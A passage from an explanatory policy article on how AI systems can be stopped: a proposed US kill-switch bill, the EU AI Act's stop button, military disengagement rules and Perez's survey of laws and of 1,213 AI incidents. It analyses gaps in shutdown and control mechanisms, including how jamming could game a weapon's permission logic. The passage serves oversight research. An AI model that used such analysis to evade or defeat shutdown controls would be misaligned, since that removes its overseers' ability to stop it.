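But court review may not end a bad order. Perez describes how, in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the judge's order. An expiry date on each shutdown order would force officials to justify continuing it.

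Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects opposition because such controls are expensive and difficult to build, although few companies would meet the revenue threshold. She says some businesses already ask AI suppliers for similar powers in their contracts. A contract is probably the quicker route for the city. It could require the supplier to cut off the AI's access on request and to give notice before withdrawing the model.

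The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. In August he argued in a CNBC interview that his office published that continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill urgent.

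If the bill fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself.

### Europe's stop button

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The provider, which puts the system on the market, must supply the system in a form that allows this. The deployer chooses who can use the button. Perez points out that no public authority is allowed to press it.

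The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply. Its preamble describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed to run it, such as water pressure monitors. An AI that sets pump speeds might therefore fall outside the list, even though its mistakes could cut off the water.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

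The Act does not define a safe state, although stopping a system without putting it in one can be deadly. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules on securing a train after it stops.

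For the waterworks, the provider would have to show what the pumps do after someone presses the button, and what happens to the AI's stored instructions. According to the Act's preamble, a system should also have built-in constraints it cannot override. This nearly describes a lock-out, but a preamble only helps to interpret the binding articles.

Other articles give different parties the power to stop a system. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An authority that finds that a system presents a risk can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The Commission can require providers of the general-purpose models underneath such systems to restrict or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez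 observes that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The provider's duties can also pass to a company less able to carry them out. If a contractor sells another firm's high-risk AI to the city under its own name, the contractor becomes the provider. The firm that built the model, and may still run it, must then cooperate with the contractor and give it reasonable technical access, mainly so that the contractor can show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

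### Guidance for industry and rules for weapons

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers much of what Montana deleted, including plans for running without the AI, but utilities are not legally required to follow it.

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, explains that under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits on time, place and conditions should end the attack or ask its operator for further input.

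Suppose jamming disrupts a weapon's navigation and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. If a single good position reading restores that permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching the jamming on and off. Oktenli argues that permission should shrink immediately but return only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation or fresh approval from an operator.

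The return rule strongly affects how quickly a jammed weapon regains permission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weapon takes ten readings a second and each has a 5% chance of appearing good during jamming. If one good reading is enough, the weapon regains permission after about two seconds on average. If it needs five in a row, the average wait is about four days, assuming the readings are independent. An enemy who could fake a good signal for half a second would defeat the second rule too, so independent confirmation is still necessary.

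One objection is that enemies could protect themselves by jamming constantly. Oktenli replies that a weapon could lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate, observe or return to a designated area.

The pumps need a similar rule. If a controller resumed following the AI's commands as soon as one valid command arrived, an unreliable network link could keep switching the pumps back and forth. Requiring ten minutes of steady contact before the controller resumes would prevent this after an ordinary network fault. After a lock-out, however, steady contact should never be enough to restore the AI's authority.

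### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding ones in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these rules stop a service or withdraw permission to use it. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

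Only three of the laws provide a way to stop a running system: the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent danger to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organisation supports it. Vietnam's law divides responsibility more clearly. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

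The proportion depends on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. These laws have similar aims, and none contains a binding duty to stop a system. Counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey omits California's robotaxi rules, which are more detailed about stopping than most of the laws it includes. The survey shows that general AI laws contain little about stopping, but rules for particular industries may contain more.

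### Stops in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. After he excluded those in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and a built-in technical cut-off for only 32. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 involved an available stop that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, either legal authority or technology:

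| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that a law letting officials order a stop would do little for the waterworks unless the city also had to build the means to carry it out.

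Perez fixed the classification scheme before coding began, and registered the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. Most of the rules for doubtful cases worked against his argument. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

However, the 80% figure is not a failure rate for stopping AI, because the database mostly contains things that went wrong. If an operator quietly cuts off a faulty system before it does harm, the event will probably never appear in it. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. When a security robot knocked over a child and continued its patrol, Perez counted the incident as having no stop, although the shopping centre withdrew its robots within days.

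The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and changed five.

The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez had the models count harm from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, on platforms as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, which lowered the share to 68%.

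The deepfake rule matters less for physical harms and agentic systems, but those results are based on few cases, and Perez had not planned the comparison. Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Only six of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involve software agents, so the study has little direct evidence about the kind of agent that might run a waterworks.

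Perez also uses "technology missing" for systems that had no way to detect a danger in time. Examples include the security robot and a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. A legal duty to install a stop button would not have given either system that ability.

Perez therefore recommends preparing for stops that fail or come too late. He would require AI-controlled equipment to have a marked manual control that lets anyone present start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. At a pumping station, that control should switch the pumps to their fixed schedule. He also proposes requiring utilities to provide customers with a defined minimum service while the AI is out of use. Montana's original bill would have required a plan for running the facility without the AI, but it set no minimum level of service.
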